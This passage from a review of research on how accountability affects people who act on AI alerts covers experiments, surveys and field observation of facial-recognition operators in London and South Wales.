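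Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, so participants with six options had no more influence over it than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. They didn't know that all six actions would fail, and could reasonably suspect that they had picked the wrong one. Their sense of responsibility depended on the choice they appeared to have. An employer could exploit this by giving operators several useless options, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against it.

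The experiment is less informative about what happens when the system is wrong. Participants rated their responsibility once, after a crash, so their ratings cannot be compared with ratings after a success. The system's part in the crash also differed between groups, because it had in effect recommended the failed action when it left participants only one, but had recommended nothing when it left all six. Participants with more options had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, which may have affected how responsible they felt.

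None of the participants had to face anyone who would hold them to account. All four groups explained their reasoning to some extent, by answering three written questions after each decision, but nobody rewarded or punished them for their explanations. The participants also probably had little experience with drones, and no real drone could crash.

### Sharing a choice with a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Their results differed from the general pattern that the drone experiment might suggest, in which people feel less responsible once a machine is involved.

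The study had 399 participants, mostly students, in the German city of Jena. In the simplest version, one person chose between an equal split of €10 each and a selfish split of €12 for the chooser and €2 for the recipient.

In another version, two people chose separately, and the unequal split took effect only if both wanted it. In the last version, a computer replaced one of the two choosers. It picked the unequal split as often as people had in earlier games, and participants knew this. A third person received the money that would have gone to the replaced chooser but had no influence on the decision.

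Before learning the result, choosers rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. They also rated how guilty they would feel if the unequal split took effect.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: deciding alone, compared with a human partner | 14.1 points higher | 7.6 to 20.5 |
| Responsibility: machine partner, compared with a human partner | 2.4 points lower | −8.9 to 4.2 |
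| Guilt: machine partner, compared with a human partner | 0.9 points higher | −10.4 to 12.2 |

Replacing the human partner with a machine did not significantly change how responsible people felt for the outcome, how guilty they felt, or how often they chose selfishly. The confidence intervals make a large difference in responsibility unlikely, but they are compatible with a moderate difference in guilt.

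The first two rows together imply that people with a machine partner felt about 16 points less responsible than people who decided alone. Sharing the decision with a machine seems to have weakened the feeling about as much as sharing it with a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected a machine to weaken it less. They reasoned that people should find it harder to pass responsibility to a computer, because it has no free will and cannot suffer blame.

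One measure did differ, with choosers feeling 18.7 points more responsible for the other chooser's payment when a machine had taken over that person's decision. This makes sense because a human partner helped decide their own payment, whereas a person replaced by a machine had no say in it.

The two experiments are compatible because they changed different things.

| | Drone experiment | Dictator game |
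|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | Removed actions that the person might have chosen | Made its own choice alongside the person |
| What the researchers compared | More options with fewer | A machine partner with a human one |
| Could the person prevent the harm? | Not on the last flight | Yes, by choosing the equal split |
| Who was harmed | Nobody | A participant who lost €8 |
| When people rated their responsibility | After the crash | Before learning the result |

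In the dictator game, either chooser could guarantee the fair result alone, so people fully controlled whether they took part in the harm, while the drone overseer with one option did not. The officer who approaches a suspect may therefore feel much the same whether a colleague or a computer identified him, as long as she can refuse to stop him. If her force required her to stop everyone the system flagged, the drone experiment suggests she would feel less responsible.

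The comparison with real software is imperfect because Kirchkamp and Strobel's computer did not give advice or send alerts, and participants knew how often it would make a selfish choice. People might react differently to a system they can't predict, a question the researchers left for later work.

An operator may also care how others would judge her for following a machine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when somebody followed selfish advice, observers assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. They did not punish the person who followed the advice any less when it came from a human. Blaming the software could therefore protect an operator about as much as blaming a colleague would.

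### When overriding more makes decisions worse

Following an AI system less is only good if people reject the wrong advice, though researchers and managers often treat lower reliance itself as a success. Suppose an operator receives 100 alerts, of which 90 are correct, and accepts them all. Her supervisor then announces that he will question her about every stop, and she starts dismissing 20 alerts in every 100, five of them false and 15 correct. She now makes the right decision on 80 alerts instead of 90.

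She now accepts five false alerts instead of ten, but she also dismisses 15 more true ones, so she decides correctly in 80 cases instead of 90. A supervisor who looks only at complaints would still be pleased. The change is an improvement only if accepting a false alert is more than three times as harmful as dismissing a true one.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment with 110 participants in each group. Participants answered a question, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Some had a reason to worry about how they would look to others, although this impression could not affect their pay. When the recommendation differed from their initial answer, the control group followed it 79% of the time. Participants concerned about their image followed it 6.9 percentage points less often, and they performed worse because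 they rejected accurate recommendations.

This experiment included an audience but no material sanction, so it tested only part of what makes people feel accountable. It still shows that being watched can make people rely less on a good system, although managers who want staff to use the software may exert the opposite pressure.

Researchers need to measure both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice to tell whether people are relying on AI better or just less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes that any test of how well people use AI should count the correct output they leave alone as well as the errors they catch. It describes a 2021 experiment in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept both its correct and its incorrect recommendations. The explanations would have seemed helpful if the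 researchers had looked only at the correct recommendations.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice. The researchers recorded each person's answer before showing the advice. For cases where the two differed, they could then calculate how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

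Employers can seldom calculate these measures from ordinary records, because operators see the alert before forming an opinion. A police force could calculate them in training by showing operators pairs of faces, some with the software's result and some without.

Many organisations try to improve how staff rely on automated advice by requiring a written reason. The effect depends on which decisions need a reason and when it is written. If a nurse has to write a reason only when she dismisses an alert, accepting it becomes the quickest way to get back to her patients. Tetlock's work suggests that people who write after committing themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

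In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing and had to accept or reject each one. The study compared 64 students randomly assigned to justify every acceptance or rejection briefly with 65 who gave no reasons. Since both groups judged each suggestion separately, a difference between them would come from writing the justifications. An employer who replaced an "accept all" button with a form asking for a reason for each decision would introduce separate judgments and written justifications at the same time, and could not tell which had helped.

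Pay and targets can undermine a requirement to justify decisions in writing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes systematic over-reliance on AI to the usual incentives, not only to the people who use it. If an operator receives the same pay and praise for accepting an alert in two seconds as for examining it for a minute, she will treat the written justification as another task to finish quickly.

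None of these experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability for people receiving AI advice. To compare them, researchers could give all participants the same mix of right and wrong alerts and tell one group that a reviewer will judge how they checked the alerts, a second that the reviewer will judge only whether they were right, and a third that nobody will review them. The early research on process accountability suggests that the first group would check more carefully. Whether they would also make better decisions probably depends on whether there is anything useful to check.

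### What changes outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments are useful because researchers can randomly assign who is accountable and for what. If the groups then behave differently, accountability is the likely cause. Finding that nurses on closely supervised wards are more careful would not show that supervision made them so. In the laboratory, researchers also know which alerts were wrong, including those that participants dismissed.

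However, researchers can study mistakes only if some occur during the experiment. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and a student encountered all 12 failures in little more than an hour. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate, an operator would encounter six false alerts in about 1,250. Participants who encounter an error every few minutes get far more practice at noticing errors, so experiments may underestimate how often operators miss rare ones.

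Operators also have other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students had to track a target while watching the gauges. The drone overseers had no other task, and would probably have been less attentive after six hours of overseeing.

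The sanctions in these experiments were mild or absent. Participants in the dictator game could lose no more than a few euros, while a police officer can lose her job. Researchers can't ethically threaten participants with anything comparable, and the effect of a serious threat is hard to predict. It could lead an officer to examine each match more closely, or to choose whichever decision is easier to defend.

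The experiments also leave out colleagues. In the dictator game, the partner was an anonymous stranger the chooser would never have to face. An operator who rejects a match may have to explain the decision to the colleague who accepted it, and may share a car with that colleague for the rest of the night. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short.

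Experiments on serving officials get closer to these conditions, but employers could also run trials during normal work. A police force that already tests its cameras with staff on a special watchlist could also have colleagues who resemble them, but are not on the list, walk past the cameras. It could tell a random half of its operators that a supervisor will discuss a sample of their decisions with them, then compare how often each group accepts false matches and rejects correct ones. Repeating the test after six months would show whether any effect had lasted.

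## Surveys of officials and of the public

A trial during normal work could show whether accountability changes an operator's decisions, but not how accountable she feels. Researchers have to ask her that, and her answer depends on which question they use.

### A questionnaire for felt accountability

*A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) presents a set of questions for public employees. The researchers took some from an older psychological scale, which covered only whether people expected to be held accountable, and added others about the account holder. An official may fully expect to be questioned but doubt that the questioner has the right to ask or can understand the answers.

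Accountable Governance reports that researchers developed the scale with 2,702 Dutch public employees in two groups. The first group worked for municipalities, provinces and the police, and the second for ministries and national agencies. The researchers adjusted the scale to fit the first group's answers, then tested it on the second group to check that it did not suit only the first.

In the version for heads of public agencies, respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 7. The "parent department" is the ministry that oversees the agency. The last column shows a possible adaptation of the scale for police operators.

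| Dimension | Number of statements | Example for an agency head | Invented version for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accountability | 2 | "I am held very accountable for our most important task." | My sergeant holds me accountable for every alert I dismiss. |
| Legitimacy of the account holder | 3 | "I am willing to work in the interest of the parent department." | It is right that I answer to my sergeant for these decisions. |
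| Expertise of the account holder | 4 | "The parent department provides constructive feedback on our work." | My sergeant knows enough about comparing faces to judge my decisions. |

Reporting the three scores separately is better than averaging them. A nurse who scores 7 for expected accountability and 2 for each of the others has nearly the same average as a colleague who scores 4 on all three. But the first nurse expects frequent questions from people she does not respect, which her manager would want to know.

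The scale leaves out part of what psychologists mean by felt accountability. None of the nine statements mentions explaining a decision, or being rewarded or punished for it, so respondents have to decide what "accountable" means. One of the three legitimacy statements is that the agency just has to comply when the ministry changes its views, and someone could agree with that out of resignation. Answers to the legitimacy statements were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.65 out of 1.

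The statements are also about an official's work in general. An operator might feel very accountable for the people she stops and hardly at all for the alerts she dismisses, and a single score would not show the difference. Researchers who study operators should ask about the two decisions separately.

### Agency heads and their ministries

In 2017 Schillemans and colleagues used the scale to survey agency heads in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They invited the heads of 1,096 agencies, and nearly 500 completed the questionnaire. The heads' average scores were 5.7 for expecting the ministry to hold them accountable, 5.1 for seeing it as legitimate and 4.6 for believing it had the expertise to judge them.

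The researchers then looked for features of an agency that predicted these scores. Each number below is the estimated change in a score when one feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 1% probability of arising if there were no real relationship. The features have different units, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Feature | Expected accountability | Legitimacy | Expertise |
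|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry could credibly punish or reward | 0.34* | 0.65* | 0.25* |
| Agency reports often | 0.34* | 0.29* | 0.39* |
| Frequent contact with the ministry | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Freedom to decide on policy | −0.16 | −0.39* | −0.20* |
| Freedom over its budget | 0.25 | 0.22* | −0.09 |
| Separate legal status | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.24 |

Reporting and credible sanctions predicted all three scores, but legal status did not predict any of them. Heads who thought that they were likely to face sanctions or rewards saw the ministry as more legitimate, although the researchers had expected heads to resent a ministry that might punish them. Depending on the type of sanction, only 2–6% of heads said that their ministry actually used it.

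These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect could be reversed. The measure of reporting included voluntary reports, and an agency head who already feels accountable will probably send more of those. A head who likes the ministry might also answer every question about it favourably. The researchers ran a statistical check for this kind of bias and found no serious problem, but the check could not establish what caused what.

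The survey also shows that officials may give little weight to a body's formal right to demand an explanation. Overman, Schillemans and colleagues report in *Comparing Governance, Agencies and Accountability in Seven Countries* how much various bodies mattered, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the heads' decisions on their agency's main task. The ministry scored 4.5, the courts 3.2 and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints from the public, 2.8. These averages exclude Australia.

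Agency heads work under different conditions from frontline operators. The heads surveyed had a formal meeting with their ministry about every two months, and their answers concerned their agency's most important task. An operator may make forty small decisions in a shift, with a sergeant in the same room. An agency head also knows what is in a report she has approved, while software may log an operator's decisions without her thinking about it. More frequent logging might therefore affect operators less than more frequent reports affected the heads.

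Heads with more freedom to decide on policy felt, if anything, slightly less accountable, but the best evidence about AI and frontline officials suggests the opposite.

### Traffic police in Henan

In a survey experiment published in 2024, researchers found that the use of AI lowered felt administrative accountability among 190 traffic police officers in the Chinese province of Henan. The term roughly means officers' sense of having to answer to superiors and oversight bodies within the administration. The researchers concluded that AI had this effect by reducing perceived discretion, or how much room officers felt they had to decide.

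This evidence is unusually relevant to operators who receive AI alerts because the participants were serving frontline officials and the researchers asked about accountability itself. Most laboratory studies measure responsibility, reliance or blame instead. The evidence also supports the prediction that discretion strengthens felt accountability.

The claim about discretion is a mediation claim, meaning that one thing affects another by way of a third. Researchers usually test such claims with two equations. Let *T* be 1 when AI is used and 0 when it is not, *M* the officer's perceived discretion and *Y* her felt accountability. Then

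*M* = *i* + *aT* + error

*Y* = *j* + *cT* + *bM* + error.

Here *i* and *j* are constants, *a* is the effect of AI on perceived discretion, and *b* is how much felt accountability rises with each extra point of discretion. AI's effect on felt accountability through discretion is *a* × *b*, and its effect through all other routes is *c*.

In an invented example, AI lowers perceived discretion by 1 point on a seven-point scale, and each point of discretion is associated with 0.4 points of felt accountability. The effect through discretion is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 points. If felt accountability falls by 0.5 points in total, the loss of discretion appears to explain four-fifths of the fall.

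The causal claim is weakest at *b*, because researchers can decide whether a scenario includes AI but not how much discretion an officer perceives. An experienced officer whose superiors trust her may report both wide discretion and strong accountability, without the first causing the second. Comparing each officer's answers with and without AI removes the influence of lasting differences such as experience, but not of anything else that AI changes at the same time. Officers might expect superiors to question the software's supplier instead of them, and so feel less accountable even if their discretion had stayed the same. They might then say that they had little choice because they already felt that the decision was not theirs.

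A better test would vary officers' discretion separately from the source of the advice. Four groups of officers would read about advice from either AI or a colleague, which they were either free to reject or required to follow. If AI lowered felt accountability only when officers had to follow its advice, the explanation would be much more convincing. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues varied discretion directly. Its participants were not officials, but they felt less responsible when they had only one option, which makes the explanation for the Henan result more plausible.

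The Henan experiment relied on what officers reported in a survey, so it can't show whether those who felt less accountable would check less carefully at the roadside. An officer who feels less answerable to her superiors also may not feel any less answerable to the driver in front of her.

The contrast with agency heads may simply be due to two meanings of freedom. An agency with more freedom over policy is further from its ministry, so its head has less reason to think about the ministry's opinion, and that distance could weaken felt accountability. An officer who uses AI still has the same sergeant, but some of the decision has moved from her to the software, and she could feel less accountable because she has less choice.

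Officers can also be wrong about how much discretion they have. If an officer is free to overrule the software but believes that she isn't, she feels less accountable than her formal duty requires, and her employer could correct the belief. If she in fact has no choice, her weaker sense of accountability is accurate, and the formal duty needs to change. Her questionnaire answers could be the same in both cases, so researchers also need to find out what happens to officers who overrule the system.

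### Recommendations that match an officer's judgement

The Henan officers thought AI limited their choice. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied how police respond when software recommends something they would not have chosen.

The participants, 124 Dutch police officers, completed 294 scenarios in total. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to help close off the area. A map showed two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. An imitation AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

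The researchers had already interviewed officers to find out which place most would choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expected the thieves to escape by motorway in a fast car, so the place near the motorway matched their judgement. The system recommended the place that matched officers' judgement in some cases and the other place in the rest, and sometimes added a short explanation.

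Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched officers' usual judgement** | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| **Contradicted it** | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A match raised trust by about 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.6. Explanations made no detectable difference. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds that an officer would choose the recommended place, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 62%.

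Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The evidence supports this only in part. Officers rated even the contradictory recommendations above the middle of the scale. The main analysis estimated how a match between the recommendation and an officer's own judgment affected trust, and how trust affected the choice to follow the system. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that a match raised the odds of following the system by only about 10% through greater trust, although it might also have affected the choice in other ways.

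Neither place on the map was the right answer, so Selten and colleagues couldn't tell whether an officer who followed contradictory advice was being careless or had learned something useful. Measuring automation bias requires advice that is known to be wrong. The researchers add that the bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of reliable automation, and their participants were using this system for the first time.

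Selten and colleagues did not measure felt accountability, but their results suggest that an officer might find it easiest to bear when the software's output matches her own judgment. She can then defend her decision by citing both her experience and the system, whereas if they conflict, she has to explain why she rejected one of them. A match can also give her false confidence, because software trained on past police decisions may have learned the same mistakes she makes.

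### Officers' feelings about being questioned

An officer who feels less accountable before a decision may still be badly upset when somebody questions it. Overman and colleagues studied police in the Netherlands and the United States and found that answering to the public could make officers proud, but also resentful and angry.

The researchers explained such differences with cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge an event. An alert could affect at least two of the judgements that mattered to officers, namely how much power they had and whether they had expected to be asked for an explanation. An officer with only a description to go on has less power over a stop, and she may not expect a complaint about a match that both the software and a colleague accepted.

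The loss of discretion that weakened felt accountability in Henan could therefore make it more distressing to be asked for an explanation later. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if true, it would affect how researchers should interpret their questionnaires. An officer who reports low felt accountability might still be unable to sleep before a disciplinary hearing months later.

### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

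The blame an operator expects should depend partly on how outsiders judge people in her position. Legal scholars and ethicists have predicted that an official who follows an algorithm can shift some blame to it, and that one who overrules it will get more blame if it turns out to have been right.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, cite some evidence that officials think this way. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation was that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that classified a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable.

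To find out whether the public would really judge officials like this, Ozer and colleagues showed over 2,700 Americans a story about a repeat drunk driver. A judge gives him probation instead of prison, and the driver later kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, the judge gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

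Participants blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm about 0.8 points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had rejected its advice about 0.5 points more. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

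The effects were small in the first experiment, and in the second, with 1,423 people, they were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. Neither experiment supported the prediction that following an algorithm reduces blame. There was only weak support in the first experiment, and none in the second, for the prediction that rejecting the algorithm increases blame.

The averages don't show that blame varied with participants' trust in experts. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, the most trusting participants blamed the judge about 33% more than the least trusting did. Only the most trusting, a minority, blamed the judge more than they would have if there had been no algorithm. The person an operator answers to may well belong to that minority, since managers who buy a system presumably trust the experts behind it.

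Ozer and colleagues also investigated why agreement might increase blame. Participants who learned that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so gave more blame. One justified this by writing "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that the opinion that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreeing, but that percentage means little because the effect itself was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also has the same weakness as the one for the Henan police, because the researchers did not control what participants thought the judge should have done.

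### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Members of the public judged doctors more harshly when they contradicted AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other.

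The researchers varied what jurors learned about AI. The article gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet a correct AI alert raised the share who sided with the patient by nearly 20 percentage points. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI made the same mistake, this seems to have helped the radiologist less than a correct alert hurt. If the five groups were about equal in size, a six-point difference from the version without AI could easily be due to chance, but a difference of nearly 20 points is very unlikely to be.

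Information about the AI's errors made a considerable difference to jurors. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that is always right, and says jurors who know otherwise sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it. An operator who dismisses a true alert might therefore defend herself better by showing how often her system gives false alerts than by insisting she was careful. She can do this only if her employer has calculated that figure and lets her use it.

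In 2026, the same team used the brain bleed case again to test whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how jurors see the mistake. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The lower figure is about the same as in the earlier experiment's version without AI, although a comparison between two experiments is only approximate.

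Both radiologists missed the bleed, so jurors were evidently judging how the radiologist reached the conclusion as well as whether it was right. This should encourage an operator who checks carefully, as long as the record shows that she did. But a second look takes time, and it could become a ritual that protects staff without helping patients, since the second reading in this case changed the verdict on the radiologist but not the diagnosis. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, adds that the experiment can't predict the outcomes of real cases. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses, and discuss the case with one another before they decide.

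A correct warning hurt radiologists more than judges, perhaps partly because the type of question differed. Jurors had to decide whether a radiologist was liable, while participants in the other experiments rated blame on a scale. The two mistakes also differed. The bleed was already on the scan, and the AI's alert proved that it could be found. The driver had not yet killed anybody when the judge released him, and a recommendation of prison did not prove that he would.

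A missed face match or a missed weapon on an X-ray resembles the bleed, because somebody can later point to what the operator overlooked in the image. A caseworker who dismisses a warning that a family may be at risk is more like the judge. If this explanation is right, face-match and X-ray operators have more to fear from overriding a correct alert than the caseworker does, but no experiment has compared them.

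### Who owes the explanation

People have opinions about who should explain a decision, as well as who is to blame for it, whether or not anyone did wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 participants in China about a hypothetical social welfare decision involving AI. They varied who had to account for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who was entitled to demand that account (political leaders, experts or citizens).

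Participants thought it more legitimate for people to give the account than for the AI system to give it, and they preferred the officials to the developers. They also preferred that citizens demand the account. This surprised the researchers, who had expected participants to favour experts because ordinary citizens may not understand the technology.

The preference for officials makes sense because a claimant can find the welfare office but may never have heard of the software company. But it puts the official in a difficult position, because she can explain what she considered and why she accepted the alert but may not know why the software flagged this claimant and not his neighbour. Her employer could give her that information or send somebody from the supplier to answer with her. Wang and colleagues measured whether people found an arrangement legitimate, so their results do not show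 that the public would blame the official for the software's mistake.

The experiments by Meier and colleagues suggest when blame might shift from a person to a machine. Their stories, set in automated driving, medicine and the military, involved a human and a machine that acted independently. In their third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

The judge gained no such relief. One reason may be that the algorithm in that story only gave advice, while Meier and colleagues' machines acted on their own. If so, an operator should expect little relief when the software sends an alert and waits for her decision. She might receive more if the software automatically locked a door or suspended a payment and she merely failed to reverse the action.

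### Does following the alert protect the operator?

The experiments with judges and radiologists only partly answer this, because every story was about a failure to act. The judge always released a dangerous driver, and the radiologist always missed an abnormality.

| Mistake | Judge | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a system that wrongly gave no warning | Slightly more blame than without a system, or no clear difference | Little or no less liability than without a system |
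| Overriding a correct warning | Slightly more blame than without a system, or no clear difference | Much more liability than without a system |
| Acting on a false warning | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row includes an officer who stops an innocent person because of a false face match, a nurse who calls a doctor unnecessarily after an alert, and a guard who searches a harmless bag that a system flagged. Neither set of experiments shows whether people would blame these operators less because they acted on an alert. To find out, researchers could repeat the judge experiment with a defendant who goes to prison on an algorithm's advice and later proves not to have been dangerous.

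The radiologist results give a rough idea of how much a recorded alert might add to the blame for a wrong dismissal. In the earlier invented example, an officer expected three times as much blame for stopping the wrong person as for dismissing a true alert, so acting was safer for her only if the alert was more than 75% likely to be right. If a recorded alert increases the blame for a wrong dismissal by the same proportion as in the brain-bleed case, from 56 to 75, or about a third, that threshold drops to roughly 70%. This is a much smaller change than the drop to 33% in the example, which also assumed that the alert would excuse a wrongful stop. The size of the incentive to obey therefore depends heavily on whether people accept that excuse.

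Procedures probably also affect whom people blame, since Meier and colleagues found that people blame whoever breaks a norm. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert by calling a doctor without examining the patient. If the hospital tells nurses to call after every alert, the nurse has broken no rule, even if the patient is well. If it tells them to examine the patient first, the nurse has broken a rule, and the alert is a poor excuse. Like the second rule, British guidance on facial recognition requires a human check, because the approaching officer must be satisfied that the match is correct.

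Operators are unlikely to know this research and will act on the blame they expect. An operator who has seen a colleague disciplined for dismissing a true alert may follow the software even when the public would forgive her for overruling it. Researchers could compare expected blame with the public's judgment by giving both groups the same scenarios, then asking operators how much blame they would expect and members of the public how much they would assign. If operators expected too much, their employers could show them the results. But operators may not be worried about blame from the public, so researchers should also give the scenarios to their sergeants and ward managers.

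## Observation of operators at work

Scenario studies show how people think they would act or judge. To find out what operators actually do, a few researchers have sat beside them as real alerts came in, or recorded them discussing real cases. These researchers can see what an operator does and hear her explain it, but they must infer what she feels. They also need permission to watch, and the organisations that give it may be unusually open or unusually proud of their work.

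### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on real crowds ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, watched the operators in their control room (usually a van), talked to officers in the street and attended briefings. He spent over 50 hours at the tests, according to *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (Fussey, Davies and Innes), which compares them with similar tests in South Wales.

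Officers heard at every briefing that an alert never proved a person's identity. Operators checked each match and passed the credible ones to colleagues on the street, as they do under today's procedures.

The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and acted on 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had correctly matched eight of the people stopped to the watchlist and had misidentified the other 14. Nobody checked the identity of the people in the 16 rejected alerts, so some of those alerts may have been correct.

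This software was much less accurate than the version used in 2024–25, when the force counted 99.5% of alerts as true. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how operators treat doubtful alerts, but little about how they treat alerts that are nearly always right.

Officers acted on all of the first seven alerts, although six were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third test, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. They acted on only 19 of the 35 alerts after the first seven. In early briefings, officers heard that human judgement was critical but also that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", which may have encouraged their initial trust. Such claims became rarer in later tests, but by then officers also had more practice and much longer watchlists, so it is unclear what made them more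 sceptical.

### Acting before the check is finished

Operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave them time to think without losing sight of the person. But every time, officers in the street tried to stop the person, even when the operators eventually decided the match was wrong. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". When operators in London disagreed with each other, they always settled it by attempting a stop, whereas those in South Wales did not.

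At the final test, in Romford in east London, officers in the street received each alert on handheld devices at the same time as the operators in the van. The force wanted the street officers to provide a second check. They never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, but they often stopped people whose match the operators had rejected. The street officers made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice.

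A second check reduces wrongful stops only if both people have to agree. In the earlier example, two independent checkers each reject 80% of false alerts. If both have to agree, 4% of false alerts get through (0.2 × 0.2). If either can start a stop alone, 36% get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), although the pair would miss only about 1% of true alerts.

In one of the two correct stops in Romford, the operators in the van had wrongly rejected the alert. Such a mistake would normally stay hidden, and this one came to light only because their colleagues ignored the rejection and stopped the person anyway.

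The researchers do not report how answerable either team felt. Each may have relied on the other to catch its mistakes, or both may have worried more about letting a violent suspect go than about stopping a stranger for a few minutes. Some officers considered the suspected offence when they judged a match, although, as Fussey and colleagues point out, it has no bearing on a person's appearance. The offence does matter when deciding whether to act, because dismissing a true alert is worse when the suspect is dangerous. An officer could reasonably stop someone on a weaker match for that reason, as long as she doesn't persuade herself that the faces look more alike than they do.

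### What the officers could not control

The time operators had to decide depended partly on where their colleagues stood. At the Stratford tests, the officers who made the stops waited so close to the cameras that a person would pass them within seconds of the alert. Placing these officers further away would have given the operators more time but made it easier to lose people in the crowd.

Equipment failures left operators even less time to decide. One day in Leicester Square, neither the radio nor the tablets worked, so an operator made an almost instant decision and ran after the man himself. When there was time to compare the pictures properly, they showed two different men, with different coloured eyes, and only one had moles on his face. On another day, the coldest of the winter, officers had to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, a description that probably fit many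 people in the street.

Even a careful comparison could not reveal that the watchlist was out of date. In Romford, officers correctly matched and stopped a 15-year-old boy whose case the courts had already dealt with. Later that afternoon he walked past the cameras again and set off another alert.

Much of the operators' difficulty also came from the alert threshold, which they had not chosen. The force used the supplier's recommended score of 0.55. At 0.64, the force's setting in 2026, the last four tests would have produced correct alerts about three people and no false ones, but would have missed five other correct matches. The force has since changed its software, so the scores may not be comparable.

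Operators in South Wales were told in training to ignore the scores and look at the faces, but they often read high scores aloud. In London, a high score influenced several decisions in favour of a stop. This probably made the operators' checks less independent, because an operator who gives weight to the score is partly relying on the same software that produced the alert.

### Too many alerts and too few

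Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving many of them, especially false ones. The best chance to see it in police work was in Cardiff in 2017, when South Wales Police used facial recognition around the Champions League football final. The software produced 2,632 alerts in four days, and operators judged 78 of them credible, or 3%. At the force's other events up to March 2018, they judged 80 of 268 alerts credible, or 30%.

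Researchers saw operators become bored and frustrated during the final. The operators accepted few alerts, but this does not prove that they had stopped looking properly. Many watchlist pictures were poor and many alerts had low scores, so attentive operators would also have rejected nearly everything. A rise in rejections of correct alerts as the days went on would be evidence of fatigue, but nobody knows which rejected alerts were correct.

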